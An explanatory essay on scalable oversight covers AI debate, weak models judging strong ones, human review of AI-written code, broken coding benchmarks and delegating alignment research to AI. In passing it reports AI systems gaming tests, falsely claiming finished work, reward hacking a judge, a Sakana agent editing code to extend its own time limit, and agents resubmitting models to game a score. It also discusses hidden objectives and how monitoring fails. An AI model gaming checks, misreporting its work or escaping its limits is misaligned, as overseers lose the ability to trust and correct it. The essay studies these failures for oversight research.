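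In other experiments, the judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a story that only the debaters could read. Short debates did not help much at first. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. The researchers hired half of New York University's debate team for the study. Julian Michael, one of the researchers, says in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that debate did significantly better and that the judges' confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

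Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison with AI models as both debaters and judges, and on a wider range of tasks. Debate again did better than consultancy, but it consistently did better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. A hidden text is only a rough substitute for greater ability, because the decisive step of a difficult proof, unlike the decisive passage of a story, may be too hard for the judge to understand even when the judge sees it.

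### How oversight changes as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. Language models of varying ability played four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to prevent this. The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win 10 games out of 11. In the debate game, two models argued over questions that often attract false answers, and a third model judged.

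They then used the results to estimate what would happen in a chain of oversight, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of steps, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
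| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI system in a simulated story | 9.4% |

At this gap, oversight by debate was hardly better than guessing. Its estimate looks far better than the rest, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. For larger gaps, the estimates fall further, with debate approaching 50%.

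More encouragingly, more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading judges, so developers could make progress by improving the judge. But the models were only playing roles in simple games, and Engels and colleagues assumed that both debaters would really compete. The percentages also come from lines fitted to the results, not from actual chains of oversight.

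### Training a system on a weak judge's verdicts

A judge who does well in a single debate may do badly once developers train a system on the judge's verdicts, because training rewards work that exploits the judge's errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can prevent this. They trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

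Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, which received more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. The judge then remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The two-point gain is less important than accuracy staying near its peak, because a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

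The critic could also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs, its critiques grew longer and longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they note that a critic may need more to explain a subtle flaw. They did not test human judges or subjects other than mathematics.

Kenton and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for the finding that, without training, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method that relies less on persuasion, in which two AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that a weaker judge can verify.

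### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

The judges in the story experiments had no opinion about the answer beforehand, but people who check real work often do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore chose judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Their experiments involved 507 people and covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two AI debaters or questioned a single AI consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

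Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but it started from below the 50% expected by chance. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least 57.6% right about one time in eleven. Debate clearly led some people to give up mistaken views, but the result is weaker evidence that debate enabled them to tell true statements from false ones.

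When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups of judges and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges' confidence after a debate was a useful guide to whether they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though only about a quarter of the judgements were that confident.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also supports debate, in this case for claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people hold strong beliefs. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested simpler methods in two experiments and found no overall advantage. In the main experiment, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. They caution that these results provide little evidence about more elaborate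 methods.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently than it helped people. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also formed panels of seven AI judges, instructed some to start from a true belief and others from a false one, and let them discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion among copies of one model can therefore make a panel's judgments worse, which is a reason not to replace human judges with many copies of a cheap model.

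### Is it better than simply asking?

Debate has usually done better than consultancy, but a consultant in these experiments argues for the wrong answer half the time. In ordinary use, a person asks an AI system for its best answer and can simply accept it. Recchia and colleagues recommend that researchers also compare oversight methods with this kind of deference, which is a much harder standard to beat.

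In the study by Carro and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash chose the true statement 92.9% of the time before any debate and without instructions about what to believe. The judges would have been right far more often if they had just asked it instead of reading a debate. Debate is meant to help when nobody knows whether the stronger system is honest or correct, whereas here there was no reason to expect Gemini to mislead anyone about the topics. But the experiment does not show that people can improve on a well-behaved model's answers.

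Jain and colleagues found a case where people did improve on an AI fact-checker's accuracy, using 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. The fact-checker, which had access to a search engine, was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for majority votes among them. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences with the least agreement, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while majority votes among people were right 71.3% of the time. When people decided those sentences and the fact-checker decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

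The researchers then had the fact-checker help people with the difficult sentences. People who saw its verdicts and confidence relied on it too much. Showing people only the search results and quotations it had found worked better, and brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, 3.6 percentage points higher than the fact-checker alone.

This worked because the fact-checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to which sentences it would get wrong, and because people did not find those sentences as hard as it did. An AI system that was confidently wrong, whether by mistake or on purpose, would not have passed its errors to a person. As people gained practice, even the quotations stopped helping, and the forms of help that pointed more strongly towards an answer made them less accurate.

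## How well do people check AI work in practice?

The judges and fact-checkers in those experiments had time set aside for checking, and the researchers knew the right answers. At work, people check AI output alongside their other duties, and often nobody finds out what they missed. The best evidence comes from software development, because AI systems now write much of the code at some companies and developers keep records of who reviewed which code.

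### When output grows faster than review

Developers usually propose a change to a program as a pull request, which colleagues can review and approve before someone merges it into the main code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

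It took ten months to reach the target. In April 2026 the average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly figure for early 2025. Some of the rise had causes other than AI, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI alone multiplied the figure by about 1.46. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

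| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra load by approving more of them without comment. Reviewers may have read these carefully before approving them, but we can't tell from the records.

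It is hard to tell whether quality suffered. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted (undid) earlier changes fell slightly. He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and the two measures can support little more than that. The merge rate depends on how strict reviewers are, so it can stay level while they let more bad code through. Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change instead of patching it. Neither measure captures undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to modify in two years.

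The total can also grow while the rate stays steady. Reverts per developer grew about 1.4 times, more slowly than pull requests as a whole. Bug fixes grew 2.6 times, faster than new features, but the researchers had no records of which bugs these were, so the developers may have been fixing old bugs or new ones.

This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools. In popular open-source projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of pull requests by AI agents, though maintainers may have read some without recording it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects accepted AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from developers with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. The reverse was true of changes people made without AI.

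*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides more reassuring evidence from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for it.

An organisation with more code than it can check can also hold some of it back. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tools, up to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

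Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so extra code achieves little unless human effort grows with it. In a simple version of their model, with one stage and equal weights on code and human effort, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

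These figures reflect more than checking, since people also have to decide what to build. They also don't show whether the extra releases were any good. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The researchers could not tell whether the apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

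### Checking a million lines with tests

With good enough tests, developers may not need to read all the code. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once under his supervision, and he merged the result after 11 days (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). He thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year.

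The change added just over a million lines. Reading them at ten lines a minute would take one person about 42 working weeks. Sumner relied heavily on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. People had written these tests in a third language to check what Bun does when it runs, so they worked equally well on both versions. He merged the change only after confirming that the tests were really running and that every one passed.

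Besides running tests, Sumner had two other copies of Claude review every line. They saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught memory errors in code that had compiled cleanly. Sumner also read much of the code himself, side by side with the original. When the agents began writing suspiciously long comments to defend workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it.

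Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the translation and failed after it. In one, the agents left a placeholder of 64 where the original used a much larger number. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests passed, but some real projects exceeded the new limit. In another, a line that worked in the developers' debugging version was missing from the released one, because Rust leaves out that kind of check when it builds the final program.

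Nineteen faults is a small number for a change of this size, but these are only the ones people have found. Sumner also has an interest in the result, since he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. But he reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the new version of Bun since June, and Willison (2026) found signs of that version in his own copy of Claude Code.

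The port suited this method unusually well. The old program already did what the new one had to do, so it served as a detailed specification, and years of work had gone into the tests. Someone who asks an AI system for a program that has never existed has no such specification or tests. They could ask the system to write the tests too, but those tests may rest on the same mistaken assumptions as the program.

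### Tests that reject correct work

People also make mistakes when they write tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers used to compare their systems. Each problem describes a real fault in an open-source program, and hidden tests taken from the original repair check whether an AI system has fixed it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently.

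They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working repair that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not specify. One description, for instance, covered a single fault, but its tests also covered two others.

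In 2024, three experts independently examined every problem to remove unfair ones, yet about 82 of the 500 still had serious faults. There may be more. The audit looked only at problems that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss tests that were too lenient.

OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 tasks are broken. This time OpenAI also found overly lenient tests. Engineers judged that in 9.4% of all tasks, the tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair could pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

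The original programmers wrote most of these tests to confirm one particular repair, not to define what every correct repair must do. A company that reused its own old tests to judge AI-written code could have the same problem, rejecting good work and perhaps accepting bad work because it passed.

### How reliable are the people?

When no adequate test exists, people have to judge the work, and a system trained on their approval may learn to exploit their mistakes. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models with rewards meant to reflect human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems.

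Other researchers later reported bugs in this study's code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often such training misleads people. But debate-training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, which used an AI judge, showed that the optimisation pressure it describes is real.

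People can also go wrong without any such training, because they tend to trust a machine that is usually right, a tendency called automation bias. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system missed a problem or gave a false prompt, even though they had the information to notice the system's mistake. That figure alone doesn't show that automation caused the errors, since pilots without it also miss things. A 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues compared students monitoring a simulated flight with and without an automated aid. Those with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while those without it missed only 3% of the same events.

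Expertise helps people catch AI errors, but experts still miss many. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists mammograms with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced radiologists both classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%.

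People who rely on AI may also become worse at the task itself. A 2025 study followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the tool and in 22.4% in the three months after.

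The study cannot establish that AI caused the decline. The patients before and after were different people, the workload may have changed, and there was no comparison group of doctors who had never used the system. Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may have stopped searching as carefully because they were used to seeing growths highlighted, without losing any ability. Practice might restore their attention faster than a lost skill. The result also doesn't apply to patients whose doctors had AI assistance, who may have been better off.

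### Watching how an agent works

Checking an agent's work often involves more than judging the final answer. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They distinguish three practices: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering the agent before it starts.

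One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average those figures across the group. Its answer was close enough to the correct one to pass, but when the researchers audited its steps, they found that it had used only one fly, whose speed happened to be near the group's average. The same method could give a badly wrong answer for another group of flies.

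Such audits take time. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart from west to east. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker but unreliable, because the explanation may not match what it did.

Monitoring in real time limits how long a person can spend on each check, because the agent keeps working while the person tries to follow. The laboratory's lead researcher on the project used a shortcut for a task about walking flies. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move alternately, so any other pattern meant something was wrong with the data. This check took seconds, but it could miss some errors. For example, some programming languages number video frames from zero and others from one. If the agent confused the two,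 every label would be off by one frame and the plot would still look right.

Steering means giving an agent guidance about its task and setting limits, such as which files it may open. It can prevent only failures that the person has thought of. The agent also has to respect the limits. When an automated research system from the company Sakana AI ran experiments that exceeded their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Sumner had a milder version of this problem with Bun, whose tests could use up a machine's resources. He found he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system restrict memory and processing power.

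Passi and Singh argue that companies give users stop buttons and approval prompts but not the knowledge to use them well. Wiener's factory owner likewise could stop the machine but did not know that he should. Passi and Singh want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for oversight, and to give the people who do it enough time and authority. Their fieldwork explains how failures escape notice, but it covered only one laboratory, so it cannot show how common this is.

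### Does better AI weaken human oversight?

The World Economic Forum article argues that people stay competent to judge work by doing it, and that as an AI system improves, it takes over more of the work that gave them practice. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may lose the ability to notice what a contract leaves out. Passi and Singh add that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

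Even so, the results may improve while oversight gets much worse. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake in 10% of its work and a reviewer catches 80% of these, so 2% of the work goes out with a serious mistake. If a better system makes serious mistakes in only 1% of its work, and the reviewer has become so inattentive that they catch only 30% of them, the share falls to 0.7%.

This comparison assumes that the amount of work stays the same. If the organisation gives the better system ten times as much work, 3.5 times as many mistakes will go undetected as before. The comparison also assumes that the mistakes are accidental and no more harmful than before. A system with aims of its own could make very few mistakes and place them where an inattentive reviewer would not look.

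People can also check more effectively by examining a random sample thoroughly instead of reading everything. If a company examines 300 out of 10,000 changes this way and finds no serious flaw, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all 10,000 are seriously flawed. That helps it decide how far to trust a system, but could still leave about 100 seriously flawed changes in use. Sampling also fails if the reviewers can't recognise the flaws even when they look closely.

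Reviewers can specialise too. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes need a human reviewer, set targets for the depth of review, and track which code people no longer read. A change to a button's colour could then go through automatically, leaving reviewers more time for a change to how passwords are handled. This works if people can tell which changes are dangerous without reading the code. Specialists also get regular practice at reviewing. To maintain the skill of doing the work itself, the World Economic Forum article suggests scheduled periods without AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot.

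Tools can help people notice more, as OpenAI's second audit shows. AI agents ran the tests and inspected the programs, and OpenAI says such flaws are now easier to detect than they were a short time ago. The engineers still found more broken tasks than the agents did, and more than twice as many tasks with lenient tests. They formed their own opinion of each task before looking at the AI analysis, to reduce the risk that they would just agree with it. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, for a total of 1,430 reviews for a single set of tests.

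## Can research on AI alignment be delegated to AI?

Alignment research is harder to delegate than ordinary software development because people use its results to decide whether the next AI system is safe to deploy. When reviewers miss a fault in ordinary software, somebody often finds it later because the program crashes or a user complains. If alignment research is wrong, people may find out only from the behaviour of a system they can no longer stop. That system may also do the alignment research on its successor, so one wrong judgement about safety can undermine all the later ones.

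The main argument for delegating alignment research to AI is speed. Carlsmith expects AI systems to accelerate work on making AI more capable, and thinks safety research will fall behind if it has to wait for a small number of human experts. A system with hidden aims could sabotage the research, but most of the dispute is about whether people could rely on it even without sabotage.

### Leike's case for delegation

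Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that people only need to align a system capable enough to make more progress on the alignment problem than they can, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. He called this system a minimal viable product, a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.

Leike thought such a system would be easier to align than a general-purpose assistant. It could work without access to the internet, and it would not need to pursue long-term goals or know much biology. It would not have to point out every flaw it knew of in a proposal if people could find them another way. It could be expensive to run, because it would not have to compete with other products. Developers have not kept to all of these restrictions. For example, the automated researchers that Anthropic tested in 2026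 searched the web and worked for up to two days.

The plan also requires alignment research to be easier for people to judge than to do. Leike argues that this is possible for research in general, citing an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which two committees judged the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees made the same decision on 77% of the papers. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees that agree may still share a mistake.

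He also argues that if people could not recognise good alignment research, human researchers would have the same problem, because someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. However, Carlsmith notes that people judge a colleague's work partly by knowing that the colleague is trying to do good research, and they may not know this about an AI system. Leike accepts that work designed to mislead may be much harder to judge, and he leaves open how much easier it is to judge work than to produce it when people cannot safely run the code they are reviewing.

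### Wentworth's case against it

John Wentworth argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that people who do not understand a problem cannot reliably outsource it. He compares AI developers to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another. This is impossible because no three lines on a flat sheet can all be perpendicular to one another, but the client knows too little geometry to follow the expert's explanation.

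Wentworth thinks most plans for automating alignment research try to improve the AI system when the main obstacle is what its users don't know. He imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. Staff inspect the model's internal states and find no sign of deception, so their manager trusts the answer. But the model has only predicted what text would usually follow such a question on the internet, without assessing the plan. Developers now train models to answer questions, which makes this exact mistake less likely, and Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler. The manager's reasoning would still be invalid, because an answer can be wrong without being deceptive.

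Trial and error does not solve the problem either, because a client who cannot see that anything is wrong has no reason to try again.

A commenter, Jonathan Paulson, objected that this proves too much, since people successfully outsource work they could not do all the time. Wentworth replied that one of three other explanations usually applies:

- The client could have done the work, like a software manager who used to be a programmer.
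- The client only needs to keep up appearances in front of people who cannot judge the work.
- The client is buying something standardised, such as a simple will.

He added that experts often notice one another's mistakes even when clients do not. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, for example, but other doctors have some idea of which treatments could work.

Paulson answered that the head of Boeing could not design a modern aircraft. Wentworth replied that a leader needs to be able to do any single part of the work, not all of it, and that Boeing's aircraft are probably far worse than they could be. The second point makes his claim hard to test, because almost any product could be better. By making it, he also concedes that clients with limited understanding can get aircraft that fly.

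Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, gave a better explanation of such cases. Even without understanding rockets, President Kennedy could have offered a reward for landing astronauts on the Moon, because anyone could see whether they had landed and come back. Louis XV could have offered a fortune for a smallpox vaccine, but nobody in his time had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked. The commenter agreed that alignment research is currently more like the vaccine case.

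Wentworth thinks people would have the same trouble if an AI system proposed the missing test and they checked only the proposal. The client in the sketch could hire someone to study geometry for her and then check their plan for checking the lines, but she would understand this plan no better than the lines. He advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn more about aligning systems smarter than people, and thinks even partial knowledge would help.

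Leike and Wentworth agree that people have to be able to judge the work. Leike says that people should discard whatever they cannot rigorously evaluate. The two disagree about how much useful work would be left.

### Experiment, formal methods and thought alone

The answer may differ from one piece of alignment research to another. Carlsmith divides research according to how people can judge it.

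Researchers can judge some of an AI system's alignment research by experiment. If the system proposes a way to make models flatter users less, researchers can train a model that way and measure how often it flatters users. They still have to decide whether the experiment was well designed and what the result means, as biologists and physicists do. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of making such decisions, because further experiments can test rival interpretations.

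Formal methods, such as mathematical proof, are another way to judge research. Carlsmith counts both ordinary mathematics checked by people and proofs checked by computer as formal methods, but considers them less central to alignment.

The remaining work can be judged only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples are predicting which dangers a new type of AI system will bring, or deciding whether an overall safety strategy makes sense. Carlsmith calls this conceptual research and compares it with philosophy and futurism, where experts disagree for a long time and no result settles the matter. The theory of relativity, though very abstract, does not belong in this group because physicists could test its predictions.

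Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental work first. Large numbers of AI systems could then test oversight methods, study what happens inside models and look for signs of hidden aims. Their results would help people decide how far to trust AI systems with conceptual research. Borrowing Leike's idea of a minimal viable product, he uses the term "alignment MVP" for a system that can safely do all of this research at least as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build one without major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

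Carlsmith acknowledges two difficulties with this plan. Oversight methods are hard to test on philosophical questions, because there are no agreed answers to check the results against. Someone also still has to combine the experimental results into a judgement of whether the alignment MVP is itself safe, which is partly conceptual work. A comment on Carlsmith's essay adds that developers can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by something objective, such as revenue, and can try again after a failure, whereas in alignment the final judgement depends on fallible people and there may be no second attempt.

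### Convincing research with hidden mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues examine this final judgement in detail. They imagine a series of AI systems, each of which helps people study the next one. Their argument, published in May 2026, goes as follows:

1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next system has no hidden objective. People can deploy the system only if the estimate is both accurate and reassuring.
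2. Producing this estimate involves hard-to-supervise tasks. People have to judge how well indirect tests apply to the next system, and then combine many results that share assumptions.
3. People will therefore make mistakes that they do not notice, and so will AI systems trained on people's judgements.
4. Mistakes in AI research will probably be harder to find than mistakes in human research.
5. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. In alignment, people might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

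They conclude that AI systems need to do these tasks reliably the first time, and that developers cannot achieve this simply by rewarding research that people approve of.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think that AI mistakes will be harder to find. One is that optimisation pressure favours mistakes that reviewers miss. Another is that AI systems make mistakes that people would not. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden aims as "scheming_test.py", which could let the model being tested recognise the test. A reviewer might not think to look for such a basic error.

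A third reason is that AI researchers share more of their training and data than human researchers do, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes. The amount of research also leaves reviewers less time for each study and makes it harder for them to see how thousands of studies depend on one another. Finally, a solution for very capable systems may rest on concepts or arguments that no person can follow.

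These reasons are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues report that when given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. This shows that AI systems produce misleading work, but the developers caught it. A direct test would compare how many serious mistakes reviewers miss in AI research and in human research. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, helped by agents, tries to find them.

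Developers do find and fix misbehaviour in the systems they release, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. Developers can therefore correct a mistake after seeing its effects if those effects appear early and do limited damage, but not if the first visible effect is a catastrophe.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if each study behind it is accurate about its own uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system has no hidden objective. Suppose each study would have a 20% chance of missing a hidden objective if the system had one. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

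Now suppose all ten studies assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If this assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten studies miss the hidden objective whenever it is false, then the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. This is about half a million times the earlier figure, even if each study is still wrong 20% of the time.

The difference greatly affects the final estimate. Suppose people initially put the chance of a hidden objective at 10%, and the studies never raise a false alarm. After ten reassuring results, someone who treated the studies as independent would put the chance at about one in 88 million. Someone who knew about the shared assumption would put it at about one in 180. Someone who knew nothing about how the studies were related could say only that the chance of all ten missing a hidden objective is no more than 20%, the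 same as for a single study.

Ten more studies with the same assumption would hardly help. Replacing five of the original ten with studies that rest on a different assumption would help much more. If that assumption also has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the first, the chance that all ten studies are misleading falls from 5% to about 0.25%.

To choose studies this way, researchers have to know what each one assumes. It is easy to notice that two studies use the same technique, but some assumptions are so common that nobody states them. Comparing studies two at a time may also miss a connection. If someone tosses two fair coins and records each result and whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new system learns to influence its own training, all the studies that assumed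 it could not will become unreliable at once.

People could ask an AI system to pick a few key studies so there is less to combine, but they would then have to trust its choice. According to Bowkis and colleagues, debate and similar methods do not give a satisfactory way to combine answers that are uncertain and depend on one another.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Some alignment research does not need a judgement of this sort, because people already have tests for the failure they want to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten failures that existing benchmarks measure, including flattering users, making claims that a source does not support, revealing private information and lying.

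For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. It then used the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks and rejected it if it had become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents saw the scores but not the test questions, and they could build on one another's methods.

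Each new model was scored by the fraction of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. For example, a model that improved from 40% to 70% on a benchmark would have closed half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their highest-scoring methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and some of the leading methods, selected for further testing, worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The models did better in almost all comparisons on Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, as one would expect if they had learned to exploit that test's weaknesses.

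Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. These researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

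The comparison was unfair, and Chen and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The human researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have had better ideas, given more time. The comparison does show that agents can try far more ideas than people can. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

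A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. They mostly resubmitted the same model hoping for a higher score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. But the monitor was an AI model, so the true number of cheating attempts could be higher, and the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

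The agents' work also gives some support to the claim that research by AI is unusually uniform. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach of training the model on its own better answers. On power-seeking, 95% shared a different approach. The agents had read the same survey of earlier research and could see one another's results, so the experiment's design may partly explain this uniformity. Similar methods do little harm when a benchmark can filter out the bad ones, but they would be a more serious problem if people treated the agents' agreement as evidence.

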